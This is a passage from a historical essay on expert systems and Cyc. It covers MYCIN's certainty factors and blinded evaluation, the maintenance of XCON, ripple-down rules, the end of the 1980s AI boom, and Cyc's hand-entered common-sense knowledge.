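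In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1985) showed that the original definition of a certainty factor was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. He proposed new definitions based on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a finding is among patients with the disease than among those without it. For supporting evidence, the certainty factor can be defined as 1 − 1/ratio, so a ratio of 5 gives 0.8 and a ratio of 2 gives 0.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 10, which corresponds to 0.9, the same result that MYCIN's rule gives when it combines 0.8 and 0.5. The Bayesian junk-mail filter multiplies ratios in the same way and relies on the same kind of independence.

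In a later article, *The Certainty Factor Model*, Heckerman argued that MYCIN's method sometimes needs even stronger assumptions than the Bayesian one. He traced the fault to treating uncertain rules as if, like logical rules, they could be applied separately. A logical rule remains valid whatever else is known, but how much a symptom should count depends on which related symptoms the program has already counted. This makes the ease of adding rules to MYCIN seem less of an advantage. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommended belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, in which the builder states which findings depend on which.

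None of this seems to have harmed MYCIN much. Adams thought that its chains of reasoning were too short and its hypotheses too simple for the errors to grow. The program also did not need to pick the single most likely organism, because it recommended drugs to cover all the leading candidates. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the 1984 book, reports that two members of the project varied the certainty factors widely and found that MYCIN's decisions hardly changed. The builders concluded that the content of the rules mattered more than the exact numbers. That fits Feigenbaum's claim, but Adams warned that the method could not do as well in many other fields.

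### WHY and HOW

A doctor could ask MYCIN to explain its questions and conclusions. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a 1978 session about a real patient, a 34-year-old man with meningitis, whose doctors did not use the program to choose his treatment. When MYCIN asked whether he had caught the infection in hospital, the user typed WHY. The program displayed Rule 545 and listed the five conditions it had already established, including that the infection was bacterial and the patient was more than ten days old. If he had also caught the infection in hospital, the rule would support *E. coli* with a weight of 0.75 and several other organisms with lower weights.

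The user then typed HOW and the number of the condition about a bacterial infection, and MYCIN listed seven rules that had contributed to that conclusion. When the user asked how it had established the patient's age, MYCIN replied that the user had entered it. Later in the session the user typed WHY twice in a row. The first reply gave the rule that had prompted MYCIN's question, and the second gave the goal rule, which needed the first rule's result to choose a treatment.

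Backward chaining makes such answers easy to produce. The program asks each question to settle a condition of some rule, and it is trying that rule to settle a condition of another. WHY moves up this chain and HOW moves down it. The explanation is therefore a record of the steps the program actually took, and anyone who disagrees with a conclusion can find the rules behind it. A companion program called TEIRESIAS helped experts trace a wrong diagnosis to the faulty rule and change it.

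The trace does not explain why a rule is true. Rule 545, for example, gives no reason why catching meningitis in hospital should point to *E. coli*. Some rules came with a justification and a reference to a medical journal, but these were for human readers, and MYCIN could not use them in its reasoning. A trace is also less helpful when the error comes from a missing rule.

### Automatic checks on the rules

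Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, tackled missing rules with a program that examined a knowledge base without running any cases. They wrote it for ONCOCIN, a later Stanford system that advised on cancer drugs. It looked for four faults:

- **Conflict:** two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
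- **Redundancy:** two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- **Subsumption:** two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other applies whenever it does.
- **Missing rules:** no rule applies in a situation where the system needs an answer.

The checker grouped all the rules that determined the same quantity in the same context, then made a table of every combination of the values in their conditions. In one example, seven rules set the dose of the drug Cytoxan according to whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Each of these three conditions had two possible values, so there were eight combinations. The checker found two conflicting rules for one combination, two redundant rules for another, and no rule for two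 more. It did not count a default rule as conflicting with the others, because ONCOCIN used defaults only when every normal rule had failed.

Consistency is very hard to check in general, but this method was practical because it checked small groups of rules one at a time, and a table with eight rows is easy to check. It would therefore miss a contradiction that arose only through a chain of rules from different groups. The tables also double in size with each additional yes-or-no condition. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a later program from the aerospace company Lockheed that also looked for rules that led back to themselves.

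A redundant rule was fairly harmless in ONCOCIN, which stopped at the first rule that succeeded, but in a system with certainty factors it causes the double counting described above. Suwa and colleagues noted that even there an expert may have written a more specific rule on purpose, to add a little weight to a general one. An expert therefore had to review whatever the checker found, including some "missing" rules for impossible patients, such as pregnant men.

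*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a revised account by the same researchers, reports that the checker found rules the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts, which usually arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment. But the checker's tables contained only conditions that already appeared in some rule, so it would not suggest a risk factor that nobody had thought of.

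A rule added to fix an error could also interact with old rules and spoil advice that had been good. *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them all after every change.

### The blinded test

In the builders' first two evaluations, specialists judged MYCIN's advice on patients with infected blood. The approval rate was about 75% in both. The builders found this disappointing, but they did not know how well a human expert would have scored. The judges also knew that the advice came from a computer, and one objected that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

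Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) removed both problems in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records, making sure to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had received served as a ninth human prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for each case without knowing who had written them or that one came from a program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

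*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* gives the fuller results. In the table, "acceptable" covers the first two rating categories. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to a majority | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
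| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and a different set of ten patients could easily have reversed the order. It also never missed a treatable organism, but even for a random sample of patients, which this was not, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small, and said that less formal tests on several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence.

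The specialists often disagreed about what was right, so the 65% does not mean that MYCIN was wrong in the other 35% of cases. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin, and so did four of the eight judges. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. A further analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* found that two judges picked at random would disagree about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten. When the analysis scored the judges' own choices in the same way, half of the judges did better than MYCIN. They may have had an advantage, though, since nothing stopped them from looking at the ten prescriptions before writing their own.

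I think the test is good evidence that, on hard cases of meningitis described in writing, outside experts found MYCIN's prescriptions about as acceptable as those of Stanford's specialists. It does not show how MYCIN would handle unfamiliar cases, because every patient had a disease that the rules were written for. It also did not test whether a busy doctor would enter the facts correctly, or whether patients would do better.

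### Why hospitals did not adopt it

MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. Its builders had wanted a majority of experts to approve its advice in at least 90% of cases before doctors used it on patients, but they later accepted that this was probably unrealistic, since nobody in the meningitis study scored above 70%. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine steps from the first design of an expert system to its general release. The blinded test was the fourth step, and the fifth was to find out whether the intended users would accept the program. Hardly any expert system had been formally studied for user acceptance.

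There were good reasons to doubt that doctors would use MYCIN. In the sample consultation, the user typed answers to 43 numbered prompts, many of them about facts already in the patient's hospital record. Few doctors at the time were used to typing, and the program gave advice on only a few kinds of infection. Yu and colleagues also left open what the program would cost and what its legal implications would be.

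A hospital would also have had to keep the rules up to date. Yu and colleagues attributed part of MYCIN's success to its knowledge of very recent research. In one of the ten cases, the recommended combination of drugs had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. Someone had read those articles and turned them into rules, and that work would have had to continue for as long as doctors relied on the program.

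## The knowledge-engineering bottleneck, 1977–1993

In a 1977 conference paper, Feigenbaum popularised the name "knowledge engineering" for the work of writing and updating a system's rules. This work soon became known as the bottleneck in building expert systems, because a computer could apply rules much faster than people could supply them.

The phrase "knowledge-engineering bottleneck" covers several difficulties. Experts find it hard to say what they know. Rules go out of date, and changing one can upset others. Expert systems are also brittle just outside their fields. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. More interviews with experts, for example, bring out more knowledge but also produce more rules to maintain.

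The history of XCON, originally named R1, illustrates most of this. XCON configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (Digital) and was probably the best-known expert system in commercial use.

### Configuring a VAX

Digital let customers put together a VAX computer from some 400 components, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Many orders left out a necessary part or combined parts that would not work together. Digital's technical editors corrected the orders and drew diagrams for the assembly workers. After several attempts to automate this job failed, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott of the shooting problem) began a rule-based program in December 1978. His paper *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how it worked.

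He wrote the rules in OPS, a language that keeps the facts about an order and its half-finished configuration in a working memory. On each cycle, OPS finds the rules whose conditions match those facts, picks one and carries it out. This changes the facts, so different rules match on the next cycle. R1 therefore worked forwards from the order, whereas MYCIN worked backwards from the choice of treatment. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, each with an average of three possible paths, but the rules were specific enough that R1 hardly ever had to undo a step.

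When several rules match, OPS has to select one. R1 relied heavily on a tie-breaker that selects the more specific rule, meaning one that uses all the facts another rule uses and at least one more.

### What experts could and could not say

An engineer at Digital gave McDermott two manuals and an outline of the task. He used them to build a prototype of about 250 rules that configured simple orders correctly. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

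Experts supplied most of the new knowledge when they objected to a faulty configuration. One objection often produced several rules, because it reminded the expert of related situations. For two parts of the task, the experts swore that they had already told McDermott everything relevant, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. They were wrong, and he later had to replace the procedures with rules.

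Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, advised builders to watch experts solve real problems instead of asking them to describe their methods. They had worked on Pride, a Xerox system that helped engineers design the paper-handling parts of copiers. Before writing any code, the team wrote down the experts' knowledge in a document of over 20 pages, with more than 100 pages of appendices. They then tried to solve new design problems by following the document exactly, which exposed some of the knowledge the experts had used but not mentioned.

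Experts also disagree with one another. The oil-services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements of the tilt of rock layers in boreholes, and based it on one expert's knowledge. Late in the project, the builders learned that his approach was very different from that of several others in the field. Consulting more experts earlier would have revealed this, but someone would still have had to decide whose approach to follow.

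The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that better interviewing could not solve the problem. He had criticised AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and he extended his criticism to expert systems in *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart. The Dreyfuses argued that beginners follow rules, as when a learner driver changes gear at a set speed, but that experienced drivers stop using rules and respond to the whole situation, drawing on thousands of earlier ones. In their view, an expert pressed for rules will fall back on the ones beginners learn, so a program built from those rules may become competent but will never be an expert.

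Knowledge engineers could reply that a program need not work the way an expert does to match the expert's results, and could cite MYCIN's blinded test. Bobrow and colleagues also believed that the right questions about specific problems would draw out the knowledge people gain through practice.

R1 provides some evidence for both sides. Its experts could not list what they knew, much as Dreyfus would have predicted. But they could see that a configuration was wrong and explain why, which was enough to build a useful program. It helped that they could inspect the configurations and that the faults involved definite things, such as slots and cables. Bobrow and colleagues warned builders away from tasks that needed common sense, an understanding of English or of people's intentions, or complicated spatial reasoning, which were largely the abilities Dreyfus had in mind.

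### How often XCON was right

In late 1979 six experts checked R1's output on Digital's 50 most recent orders and spent about an hour on most of them. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned finer details than the human editors worked out. Digital began to use the program in January 1980, and people there expected it would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

Between May and December 1980, however, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes: a wrong description of a component, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a mistake in the data entered, and a misunderstanding by the person reporting. Only the first three were faults in R1, so R1 was at fault in roughly 24% of orders. This is close to the rate in the test, 12 mistakes in 50 orders. The test had been a fairly good guide, and people had expected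 too much improvement too soon.

According to Bobrow and colleagues, by 1986 XCON was configuring over 97% of orders for VAX-11 machines, more accurately than people had. The 97% is the share of orders it handled, not its accuracy, which other accounts put at 95–98%. A widely repeated estimate that it saved $25 million a year is harder to verify. Bobrow and colleagues had been told that the system repaid its development cost, which included over 50 person-years of work, every few months. A large saving is plausible, because customers paid only when their machines worked, and one missing part could delay a whole system.

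### Twelve rules a day

In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, who worked at Digital, wrote that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company later set up a training programme for such work, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

XCON had about 3,500 rules by 1986. A year later, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) put the number at 6,200 and reported that about half the rules changed every year, which works out to about 12 every working day.

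Much of this work expanded the system rather than correcting mistakes. Bobrow and colleagues analysed about 2,500 rules that Digital had added to the original system. About half refined its existing knowledge, 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% extended the task itself, for example to the layout of cables. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues found in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993) that some products of the telephone company AT&T changed nearly as fast as Digital's. The maintainers could not choose when to update the knowledge base, because customers could not order a new product through the system until its rules were ready.

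Changing a rule is risky because its effect depends on the other rules. Consider an invented pair:

1. If the task is to place a disk drive, and the main cabinet has a free slot, put the drive in the main cabinet.
2. If the task is to place a disk drive, and the main cabinet has a free slot, and the order includes a tape unit, put the drive in the second cabinet.

Suppose rule 1 already exists and an engineer adds rule 2 because a tape unit fits only in the main cabinet. Rule 2 is more specific, so OPS now selects it over rule 1 whenever an order includes a tape unit. As the engineer intended, rule 1 no longer applies to those orders, although its text hasn't changed.

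Another engineer later finds that rule 1 sometimes overloads the power supply, and adds a condition that the main cabinet must have power to spare. For an order with a tape unit and plenty of power, each rule now uses a fact that the other does not. Neither is more specific, so OPS has to use some other tie-breaker and may choose rule 1. The disk then takes the slot that the tape unit needs, even though neither rule is false and rule 2 has not changed.

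In R1's early years such problems seem to have been manageable. McDermott reported that the team added major new abilities with almost no change to existing rules, but he found that adding knowledge piece by piece left the program convoluted. When his group rewrote it in 1980, the number of rules fell from 750 to about 500, even though the new version could do more.

In 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily, but Soloway and colleagues noted that it was becoming harder to change. Digital was therefore rewriting it in a new language, RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". Wright and colleagues explain that the products had become too complex for one person to know, so Digital also found ways to divide the rules into modules in which each maintainer could specialise.

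AT&T avoided some of the trouble by limiting what its engineers could write. They described products in C-Classic, a language that could not express negation and allowed only a restricted form of "or". These limits made automatic consistency checks practical. The program often caught contradictions before anyone used the knowledge base, and Wright and colleagues had no major difficulty describing their products within the limits. The checks could not detect that a consistent description had gone out of date.

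Sometimes a change in the world makes a whole knowledge base useless. Xerox spent three months on Darn, a prototype that helped technicians repair a troublesome disk unit, and the project then paused for three months. By the time work resumed, the company had replaced the unit with a simpler one that technicians could repair by swapping a single circuit board.

### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney developed ripple-down rules, a different approach to maintenance, in the late 1980s after struggling to maintain a program that interpreted thyroid tests. They had noticed that experts justify their conclusions rather than explain how they reached them, and that the justification depends on the case at hand and the alternative being rejected. Ripple-down rules store each rule together with that context.

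In the disk example, suppose an expert wrote rule 1 for an order without a tape unit, and the rule gives the wrong answer for a new order that includes one. The expert enters the right answer. The program displays the old and new orders together, and the expert selects a difference that justifies the new answer, in this case the tape unit. The program then attaches a new rule based on that difference to rule 1 as an exception, and tests it only when rule 1 has matched.

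The expert corrects an old rule by adding exceptions, never by editing it. If rule 1 later needs a condition about power, the expert adds another exception, which the program tests after the one about tape units. The tape exception therefore keeps its priority, and the fault described above cannot occur. The original order also keeps its correct answer, because the expert had to choose a condition that this order does not meet. Other old orders have less protection. If rule 1 gave the right answer for an earlier order with a tape unit, the tape exception will change that answer too, unless the program checks its stored cases.

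A pathologist at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used the method in the early 1990s to build PEIRS, which added interpretations to laboratory reports. He wrote the rules himself, without a knowledge engineer, while the hospital was using the system, which grew to about 2,000 rules. One drawback of the method is that an expert may have to enter the same exception in several places. Another is that the simplest version gives only one conclusion per case, so it is better suited to interpreting a blood test than to arranging 90 components in cabinets.

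### Advice from outside the field

A well-maintained system can still fail on a case it does not cover. McCarthy gave an example in a 1984 article, "Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense". If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss long before the two weeks ended. McCarthy assumed a doctor would know that the diarrhoea also needed treatment. He described what the program would do but did not print a session, so his example is weaker evidence than the consultation records in the 1984 book on MYCIN.

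The mistake follows from how such systems work. MYCIN had rules linking organisms to drugs but, as Bobrow and colleagues point out, no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how treatment cures it. They add that the rules in such systems often do not include their own limits. A human specialist who lacks the knowledge to treat a patient can refer the patient to someone else. MYCIN could assign low certainty to a conclusion, but only from its existing rules, and none of them covered fluid loss.

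Some research programs reasoned from principles instead. Sophie, for example, could predict how a device would behave and work out which part might be broken, but programs like it were usually too slow for practical use.

XCON's field was narrow enough for its builders to add most missing cases as they arose, but some of their assumptions about the job were wrong. They had designed the program to add any part that an order lacked. In July 1980 a factory manager complained about this. The factory assembled what it could of an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so a diagram that included the added parts was useless. The problem affected about 20% of orders. The team changed the program to produce a second configuration that left out any component whose required parts were missing.

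Another remedy is to give doubtful cases to a person. In *Knowledge Science and Technology*, Gaines (2000) quotes an account of an expert system that monitored fermentation tanks at the drug company Eli Lilly. It paged an expert or his assistant whenever it detected a problem or was unsure about a tank, and saved the expert 40 hours of work a month. The expert and many of his experienced colleagues later took early retirement, which must have left fewer people to answer its calls or correct its rules.

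### Why the boom ended

Gaines recalls that the main international AI conference drew over 7,500 people in 1985 and felt like a rock concert. One forecast that year was for the AI market to grow almost sixfold by 1990. That growth does not seem to have happened, and by 2000 most of the firms that had sold expert-system tools no longer existed.

Some researchers had expected trouble. A 1984 panel discussion, printed as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), opened with Drew McDermott describing an "AI Winter" in which companies and governments lost interest and funding disappeared. He thought it unlikely, but Roger Schank of Yale University was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had little training in the field, and Schank expected their managers to blame AI when the results disappointed them. John McDermott, also on the panel,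 replied that disappointed customers would become better informed.

According to Bobrow and colleagues, Digital almost cancelled R1 three times, largely because the word "expert" had led people to expect a program that made no mistakes. They also said that vendors sometimes exaggerated what their tools could do and understated the work involved. Overselling probably explains part of the disappointment, but not why the systems were hard to build and maintain.

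Hardware is another explanation. Special AI computers were the largest item in the 1985 forecast and made up about half of that year's market. Many tools ran only on expensive workstations designed for Lisp, and their makers lost their market when ordinary computers became fast enough. Digital had already begun to move away from Lisp. Its engineers expected a version of OPS written in a faster language to cut the time for an average order from about 15 minutes to 1.5.

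Cheaper computers helped some expert systems despite the collapse of the hardware makers. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, quotes the AI researcher Alan Bundy on the success of small commercial systems in Britain, which typically had fewer than 100 rules and ran on a personal computer. Bundy had not expected such a simple method to solve so many useful problems. Large systems had a poorer record. Of six landmark systems that Shadbolt discusses, four never got beyond the prototype stage, though XCON was still in use. This is roughly what one would expect if maintenance was the main technical limit, since a few people can maintain 100 rules.

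Gaines offers a more favourable explanation, that once people understand how an AI method works, they treat it as ordinary software and stop calling it AI. He calls this the Michie effect, after the British AI pioneer Donald Michie. His main example is "business rules", which let managers state a company's procedures separately from the rest of a program. One firm that had sold a well-known expert-system tool went on to supply such software. Shadbolt had similarly complained in 1989 that people who called expert systems routine were denying the technology credit for its successes.

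This explanation is convenient for people who had worked in the field, but the way the companies described their own work gives it some independent support. Teknowledge, one of the first expert-system firms, used to tell audiences on its closing slide that knowledge engineering was more than software engineering. By 1986 it had added a second line, "(But not much more.)", according to Bobrow and colleagues.

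## Cyc, 1984 to the 2020s: common sense entered by hand

Most builders of expert systems limited brittleness by choosing a narrow field. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, instead tried to cure it by entering more knowledge by hand. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, to write down in a formal language the everyday knowledge that adults take for granted. The work went on for about four decades, and no other project has taken this approach as far.

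Two of Lenat's earlier programs, AM and Eurisko, had used hand-written rules of thumb to look for new ideas in mathematics and other fields. Both found interesting things at first but then stopped finding them. Lenat concluded that they had too little knowledge of the world.

### The argument of 1985

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that one very large knowledge base would relieve both brittleness and the shortage of labour. When people's specialised knowledge doesn't cover a case, they fall back on more general knowledge. Some of this is in encyclopedias, and some is common sense that encyclopedias leave out because readers already know it, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. People also draw analogies from everything else they know. A doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an invading army and look for a way to contain it. On this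 view, MYCIN's advice on McCarthy's cholera patient was bad because the program had no general knowledge to fall back on.

The same knowledge base was meant to make new knowledge easier to enter. Builders of expert systems often copied an existing rule and edited it, but a system with a few hundred rules seldom contains a close match. A large system would nearly always contain one, and the program could do some of the editing itself. For example, if bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons, the property "susceptible to drugs" suggests a new one, "susceptible to weapons". Lenat and colleagues admitted that some matches are useless, such as matching juries with doughnuts because juries have 12 members and doughnuts come in twelves.

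According to Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, a history of the project published in 2025, the team originally planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993. A typical article was one paragraph long and took one person about a day to encode, and the whole job would take 150 person-years.

Encoding was slow partly because English is so ambiguous. One article described grebes, a family of water birds, as having small wings. Lenat and colleagues listed six things this could mean, including that the wings are short in centimetres, short for a water bird, or short compared with the grebe's other parts. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are smaller in proportion to its body than those of a typical water bird.

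The team later turned from the contents of the articles to the knowledge their writers had assumed. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By then the project had taken about a person-century of work, and the knowledge base held roughly 10⁵ concepts and 10⁶ hand-written axioms. That comes to about 10,000 axioms per person per year, or 40 per working day.

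Lenat thought that a program could not collect this knowledge by reading, because it would need the knowledge in order to read. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated," it refers to the demonstrators. In his view, statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases. People would have to enter the first million axioms by hand, and from the mid-1990s the program would use them to read and learn the rest.

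### From certainty factors to arguments

At first every assertion in Cyc had a numerical certainty, much like MYCIN's certainty factors. In a 1990 mid-term report, Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha explained why this failed. One person might give two assertions the values 95 and 94, meaning only that the first was more likely. Another might give two other assertions 94.4 and 94.6, again meaning only that one was more likely than the other. The program then compared all four numbers, although nobody had compared the first person's assertions with the second's.

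An invented example shows the harm. Suppose that the knowledge base contains these three assertions:

- **A (95):** You can usually see the nose of someone who is facing you.
- **B (94.4):** You usually can't see the nose of someone wearing a surgical mask.
- **C (94.6):** You usually can see the nose of someone whose mask is pulled down to the chin.

Whoever wrote B and C wanted C to win when they conflict, and it does. But somebody else wrote A, which outranks B. If Bob wears a mask and faces Ann, the program concludes that Ann can see his nose through the mask. Raising B to 95.1 would fix this case, but B would then outrank C and any other assertion between 94.4 and 95.1. Lenat describes builders of expert systems adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule slightly stronger than another. He thought this was unmanageable with dozens of people writing hundreds of thousands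 of rules.

Lenat and Guha could not drop the numbers and treat every assertion as true either, because they estimated that only about 5% of the knowledge held without exception. They made most assertions true by default. To answer a question, the program collected arguments for and against each possible answer and compared them, using other assertions written for that purpose.

In the example, A gives an argument that Ann can see Bob's nose, and B gives an argument that she can't. A separate assertion states that A is less likely to hold than B, so the answer is no. If someone then adds that Bob has pulled his mask down, C gives a new argument that she can see it. Another assertion ranks C above B, so the answer changes to yes, as it could in default logic. The builders can see exactly which comparison determined the answer and change it without affecting any other.

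People still have to supply the comparisons. A million assertions form about 500 billion pairs, too many to rank one at a time, so most comparisons must come from general principles. When no principle applies, the program has no basis for choosing between the two arguments.

The result also depends on which arguments the program finds. If its search misses the argument from the mask, it has nothing to weigh against the argument from A. Lenat explains that the team gave up completeness, the guarantee of finding everything that follows, in return for a more expressive language and faster answers. They had begun with a simpler notation that listed the properties of each concept, but it was poorly suited to statements about beliefs or about three things ("Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio"). The richer language made general reasoning very slow, so they wrote special-purpose reasoning programs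 for common kinds of question, eventually more than a thousand. According to Liu, the team found by 2007 that the system ran faster with its most general reasoner switched off, and in 2010 they switched it off for good.

### Two contexts that disagree

Some conflicting statements don't need to be ranked because each is right in its own circumstances. Cyc's builders originally put all assertions in one pool and tried to make each one hold regardless of circumstances. They later assigned every assertion to one or more contexts, called microtheories, which are groups of assertions that share a list of assumptions. Cyc required consistency only within each microtheory.

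Lenat illustrates this with two contexts. One assumes, among other things, that people are sighted and that there is enough light, and it contains the assertion that you can usually see people's noses. The other assumes total darkness and contains the assertion that you cannot see anything. Keeping these assertions in separate contexts prevents them from contradicting each other, which matters because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

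The program can still use an assertion from one context in another, but it must add, as a condition, any assumption the two do not share. In the dark context, the assertion about noses becomes "if there is enough light, you can usually see people's noses". Since there is no light, the program cannot use it to conclude that people's noses are visible.

This works only if somebody has written the assumption down. If whoever wrote the first context forgot to mention light, the assertion carries over without that condition and the conflict returns. Whoever writes a context has to anticipate when its assertions will fail, the same difficulty that made expert systems brittle.

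Microtheories also leave open which context a question belongs to. Suppose the power was out during a burglary, and an investigator asks whether a witness could have seen that the burglar had a broken nose. If the program reasons in the ordinary context, it will answer yes. Every assertion it used may be correct in that context, and a consistency check would not reveal the mistake. The investigator or the program has to recognise that the power cut matters.

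In 1995 Cyc had hundreds of long-lived contexts, called microtheories, for situations such as weddings, camping trips and supermarket shopping. By 2010 it had more than 20,000, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy. Liu quotes a study from that year by Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran, who examined a version of Cyc released to researchers. They found that even a trained person who knew the system could easily need several minutes to choose the right microtheory for a new piece of knowledge.

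The common sense entered into Cyc also had gaps. One version concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue, because it contained an assertion that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but none that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape. In an exercise on possible attacks on the Hoover Dam, which stands in a desert, the program proposed a school of 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives. Such mistakes are usually easy to correct once somebody notices them, but most are harder to notice than these two.

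### What people used it for

In 1995 Lenat described several modest, sensible prototypes. One looked for impossible entries in company records, such as employees hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. A conventional program can check for any of these errors, but its author must think of each one in advance. Cyc could in principle infer that such entries were impossible from what it already contained about birth, work and emergencies.

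That year Lenat's group left MCC and became a company, Cycorp. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that turned to Cyc for help with preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases. Very few of these projects left a detailed public record.

The Cleveland Clinic's use of Cyc is one of the better documented. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system in which doctors looking for patients for clinical studies could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). The system was supposed to find the right patients and give its reasoning for each choice step by step. Liu adds that it offered several formal fragments for each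 request, and the doctor clicked on the ones that matched. This was a useful safeguard, but it left the hardest part of understanding the request to the doctor.

Lenat said in 2019 that the Cleveland project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions used to answer requests had already been there. This is the best evidence that broad knowledge carried over to a new field, but it comes from Cycorp, and no one compared the system with one built only for heart surgery. Some former employees, writing anonymously online, suspected that specialised software would have served several clients as well or better, though their accounts are also hard to verify.

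### Learning by reading

The hand-entered knowledge was only meant to be a start. Around 1991 Lenat hoped Cyc would reach 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which it would learn more easily by reading than from people. In November 1995 it had about a million axioms, and Lenat wrote that his hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years were "very high". In 2001 he planned to have the public enter knowledge over the internet, and expected 100 million assertions by 2007.

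Liu puts the eventual total at about 30 million, and says it took some $200 million and 2,000 person-years to reach. In Lenat's last paper, published in 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that people still checked each axiom by hand before it entered the knowledge base. They proposed combining systems like Cyc with language models, partly because the language models were often better at turning English into a formal language.

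The totals also provide a rough test of the claim that knowledge becomes easier to enter as the knowledge base grows. The team added about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995 and an average of about 15,000 after that, a far smaller acceleration than Lenat had predicted. Liu finds a sharper change late in the project, when the cost per assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015, and suggests that many of the later assertions covered specialised business matters that clients had already written down. These figures come from scattered public statements and are not entirely consistent.

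### Failure, or an unfinished foundation?

Liu judges Cyc a failure because it never showed general intelligence or learned by itself. Lenat, by contrast, was speaking of Cyc's "doneness" by 2016, and said that most of what remained to be added belonged to specialized fields such as finance or cancer medicine.

Others have praised the methods more than the results. Guha told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as its ways of representing context and organising hierarchies, had affected most people's lives. Marcus's *Doug Lenat 1950–2023* quotes a researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades, and who still considered Cyc unmatched in the range of thoughts it could express. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agreed that AI needs extensive built-in knowledge, but took Cyc as evidence that logic alone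 was not enough.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because a language can be very expressive even if the program that uses it never learns to read. Cyc had not learned to read by the deadlines Lenat set. It is much harder to say whether all that knowledge made Cyc less brittle. In 2015 Marcus and Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to symbolic methods, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Several organisations had evaluated it but kept the results private.

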